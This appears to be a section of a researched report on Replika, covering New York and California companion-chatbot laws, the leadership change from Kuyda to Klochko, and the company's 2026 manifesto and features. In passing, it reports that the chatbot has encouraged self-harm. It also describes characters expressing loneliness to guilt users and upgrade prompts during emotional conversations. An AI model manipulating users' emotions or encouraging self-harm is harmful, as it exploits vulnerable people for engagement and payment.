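New York and California acted faster than the federal government. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Both laws cover companion chatbots such as Replika.

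New York requires Luka to tell users they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear when a conversation begins, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Luka must also have a way to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

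SB 243, as enacted, is less strict about notices to adults. Luka must tell them that the character is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Luka could argue that anyone who downloads an AI companion app already knows the character is an AI, although a character that calls itself "real" would undermine that argument.

California's requirements on suicide go further. Luka must maintain a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on its website. The procedure must include referrals to crisis services, and from July 2027 Luka must also report each year how many it made. Replika was already making such referrals in 2021, so Luka may find it harder to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, which some users' screenshots show it has done.

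SB 243 gives minors extra protection. The company must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. But these duties apply only when the company knows the user is a minor. Replika takes users' word for their age, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 may get none of this protection. The knowledge requirement gives Luka little reason to adopt the stricter age checks that Kuyda rejected.

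The California law also includes a private right of action, which lets people sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Someone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

KQED's *AI Companions Can Be a Seductive Risk for Teens* described SB 243, then a bill, as protecting users from the "addictive, isolating and influential aspects" of chatbots. The enacted version does little to protect adults from these. Luka can still sell romance by subscription in both states, and neither law prohibits a character from saying it misses an adult user or sending a blurred picture that leads to a payment page. A customer who felt manipulated into subscribing would have to rely on general consumer protection law, as the three groups did.

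## Who has led Replika since Kuyda

Dmytro Klochko, previously Luka's chief operating officer, became chief executive in 2025. Kuyda gave up that position but did not leave Luka entirely. New York and California still let Luka sell romantic companionship to adults, so the company's leaders make most of the decisions about how Replika treats those users.

### When Klochko took over

The published accounts do not give an exact date for Kuyda's departure. Business Insider reported it on 9 October 2025. Its headline said that Kuyda "is stepping aside", but according to the article she had already stepped down earlier that year. MindSite News puts her departure in "early 2025".

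The evidence from that spring is mixed. On 2 April, Senators Padilla and Welch sent letters to the chief executives of three companies. The letter to Chai is addressed to William Beauchamp (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, 2025), but the senators' press release does not name the recipient at Luka. CNN, reporting on the letters, still called Kuyda the chief executive. NeuronFeed's *What Replika Is*, a short company profile, says that "regulatory correspondence" listed Klochko as chief executive as of May. It does not identify the regulator or the document, so the claim needs confirmation. If CNN and NeuronFeed are both right, Klochko took over in April or May, which is slightly late for "early 2025" but possible.

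The titles that interviewers gave Kuyda are a poor guide to who led Replika. TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), a summary of an interview on 15 May, called her Replika's founder. Twelve weeks later, TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash, AI psychosis* (2025) called her its CEO. An undated podcast note from Sources, a technology newsletter, called her chief executive of both Replika and her new company. The mistake was easy to make because writers often copy titles from older coverage and Kuyda was still giving interviews about Replika.

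It is therefore uncertain who was chief executive when the groups filed their complaint on 28 January 2025. It was probably Kuyda, since less than four weeks of the year had passed. The uncertainty is not very important, because the groups complained about the company, and nearly everything they could have seen by then dated from Kuyda's time in charge. Klochko was also an insider, since a chief operating officer is normally one of a company's most senior managers.

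### What Kuyda kept

Kuyda remains an adviser to Luka, keeps a creative role and, by her own account, is the company's largest shareholder. The chief executive decides what the company builds and how it advertises, and as an adviser Kuyda can only make suggestions. But shareholders normally elect the board, which can replace the chief executive.

Luka is a private company and doesn't have to publish a list of its owners, so outsiders cannot easily check her claim. It is plausible, because founders who sell few shares tend to keep much of the company. According to NeuronFeed, Luka has raised only about $11.2 million from investors, in four rounds, and has funded itself mainly through subscriptions. Even so, the largest shareholding may be well below half, and without knowing how the votes are divided, nobody outside Luka can tell whether Kuyda could overrule Klochko.

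Interviews with Kuyda, Replika's founder, suggest that she stayed close to the product. When she spoke to Rödder in October 2025, she still said "we" when talking about Replika, and she described a version in testing that could connect to a user's email, calendar, Spotify account, chats and purchases. She said that no human being has access to all that data. In August she had explained that Luka was still running a language model from around 2020 for users who refused to give it up. According to TBPN Digest, she argued that replacing the model behind an established relationship provokes a worse backlash than a hardware upgrade does. Running the old model is an unusual expense for a software company, and in explaining it Kuyda acknowledged how attached some customers are.

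### Wabi and her reasons for leaving

Kuyda's new company is Wabi. Its users describe a small app in ordinary words, and an AI system builds it. They can share the app with friends or adapt other people's apps. Wabi raised $20 million in its first funding round, according to All Global News' *Replika Founder Launches Wabi* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika founder Eugenia Kuyda launches Wabi* (2025). Wabi publicly released a shared assistant for group chats on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

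Kuyda explained the move in *This founder isn't hiring junior engineers anymore*, an interview with Platformer's Casey Newton. She wanted to work with 10 to 15 people again "instead of 100-plus people". After ten years of working on a chatbot, she had also come to think that chat could not be the main way people use AI. She compared today's chatbots to MS-DOS, the text-based system that most people abandoned once Windows let them click on things instead. Neither reason concerns the complaint, and there is no public evidence that it influenced her decision.

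Kuyda also told Newton that most subscription apps in the health and fitness category would disappear, because they sell aggressively at sign-up and soon lose the customer. Replika is in that category in the App Store, but its commercial strength is that many people keep coming back, and the dispute over the complaint is largely about why they do.

### Klochko's public record

Klochko has said much less in public than Kuyda, who kept giving interviews about Replika after he replaced her. MindSite News describes him only as an entrepreneur. A short biography on Replika's *Press & Research* page says that he grew up in Ukraine "through poverty and war" and that his own Replika is called Lisa. It says that he recently talked with Lisa about Fleetwood Mac's album *Rumours* for a few hours and then went out and bought the record, which it describes as "the whole point of Replika."

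Luka evidently means this as a story about a chatbot that sends people back into the world. The three groups might focus instead on the few hours of conversation. A long conversation about music is harmless for most people, but it is an odd model of healthy use for a company accused of fostering dependence.

The fullest statement of Klochko's views is Replika's *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, a manifesto published under his name on 15 May 2026 to introduce the rebuilt app. Its main argument is that other companies build AI for tasks and do not care what people do with the answers, while Replika's purpose is to help people "flourish in real life", with strong relationships, better health and a sense of meaning. The new Replika is supposed to follow up on earlier conversations, know who matters to the user and nudge the user to contact them, and it might also send a poem "just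 because".

This seems consistent with Kuyda's aims. She had told Rödder seven months earlier that Luka wanted to help people "flourish and become happier", and she told Newton that this had always been the aim. In May 2025 she already argued that AI companions could turn people's attachment to their phones into real connection with others. Klochko has made her argument central to the product's marketing and says Luka has now built the app around it.

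### The new features and the old complaint

The prompts to contact other people are the most promising change. The groups had alleged that Replika displaces human relationships, and a chatbot that regularly suggests calling a friend could reduce that risk. But Luka has not said how often the prompts appear or whether users act on them. It also has a financial reason to be cautious about them, since users who spend more time with friends may not renew their subscriptions.

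The follow-up messages are harder to judge. Suppose a user mentions a job interview on Monday. On Wednesday the character could ask how it went, or it could say that it has been lonely and missed the user. The same notification system could deliver either message, and the user asked for neither. Asking about the interview shows interest in the user's life, while claiming to be lonely expresses a need that the software does not have. Such expressions of need made some users feel guilty in the posts that Laestadius and colleagues collected. Klochko's manifesto promises the first kind of message but does not rule out the second.

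Luka also still describes the software as if it had feelings. The manifesto's argument ends with "We're building AI that cares", which echoes the App Store description of 2022. The phrase is a strange choice after the complaint, though a reader could take it as a slogan about the company's intentions, and the FTC would probably have trouble treating it as a factual claim.

Luka's position on romance is also less clear than some coverage suggests. NeuronFeed says that in 2026 Luka "firmly repositioned" Replika as a wellness product instead of a romantic partner. According to *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado*, a Spanish-language article published by Desde Abajo in September 2026, Replika says it has limited explicit romantic content and added active warnings about emotional dependence. The article adds that, judging by comments in user forums, people still develop feelings for their AI companions.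 Yet Replika's help pages still list a "Romantic Partner" setting and unblurred romantic selfies for subscribers. Luka may have restricted the most explicit material while continuing to charge for romantic features.

The cheaper paid plan costs about $10 a year more than a subscription did in early 2023, and only subscribers get full memory. A character that remembers more can presumably follow up better, so paying users are likely to get more of the attentive companion that Klochko describes. This is an ordinary way to price software, but it keeps the link between closeness and payment that the groups objected to.

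### Claims about research

The manifesto's claims about science are its weakest part and the part closest to what the complaint objected to. The groups had accused Luka of misstating scientific studies in its advertisements. Klochko writes in it that researchers at Stanford and Harvard found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection rather than replacing it, and that people become more social and more confident.

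The Stanford survey by Maples and colleagues does not support such a strong statement. Most of the students did not say whether Replika had affected their contact with other people, and a single survey could not show that anyone had become more social. The manifesto does not identify a Harvard study. Klochko may have meant De Freitas's research on loneliness, but De Freitas also led the study of how companion apps manipulate users who say goodbye.

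The manifesto quotes two users instead of reporting results, and credits the quotes to papers from 2020 and 2023. One user said that Replika had encouraged them to look for ways of "engaging socially with other people", which fits Klochko's claim. The other said that they lost their fear of judgment when they told "someone" how they really felt. That is a benefit of talking to Replika, but it isn't evidence about the user's relationships with people. Neither remark can show how Replika usually affects its users.

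This could matter legally because, under the FTC's policy on advertising evidence, a company that says studies prove something must have studies that prove it. The manifesto is on Replika's website, below a button inviting the reader to get started, so the agency could reasonably treat it as advertising. Even if Luka persuaded the agency that this is not a health claim, it would still have to produce the research it refers to.

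### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a new free account could check whether a Replika character still sends blurred pictures, says it misses the user, or claims to be alive. A careful test would use many accounts over several weeks, because the character may behave differently as the relationship develops. Testers could also record how often Replika suggests contacting a friend, how often it suggests upgrading, and when, if ever, the warnings about dependence appear.

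Readers can check Facebook's public ad database, the source of the 2024 advertisements, to see whether Luka still promotes selfies and flirting there. Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of Luka's advertisements since the relaunch. Until someone does, the manifesto is better evidence of how the company wants people to see Replika than of how it finds customers.

Answering other questions would require Luka's own records. Outsiders can see an upgrade prompt appear during an emotional conversation, but they cannot easily tell whether the emotion triggered it. They also can't see whether people who receive the new prompts end up with more friends, or whether the biggest spenders are the most distressed. If Luka ever connects Replika to users' email and purchases, as Kuyda said it was testing, the company will know far more about when a person is vulnerable. It could use that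 knowledge to offer timely help or to make a sale.

### Who is responsible for safety

Luka has not publicly named a head of safety or policy. Kuyda told Rödder that the company had "always had a strong safety team" but did not say who led it, one of the questions the senators had asked in April 2025. The company's press page names only Klochko and gives a general email address.

When Luka commented on safety under its new chief executive, it did so through an unnamed spokesperson. The day after the attorneys general sent their letter in August 2025, the spokesperson told 404 Media, for its article *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, that Replika was only for adults. The spokesperson also said that Luka devoted significant resources to "robust age-gating at sign-up", filters, and guardrails that direct users to help. But "robust" overstates the age check, because Replika takes new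 users' word for their age and so stops only children who answer honestly.
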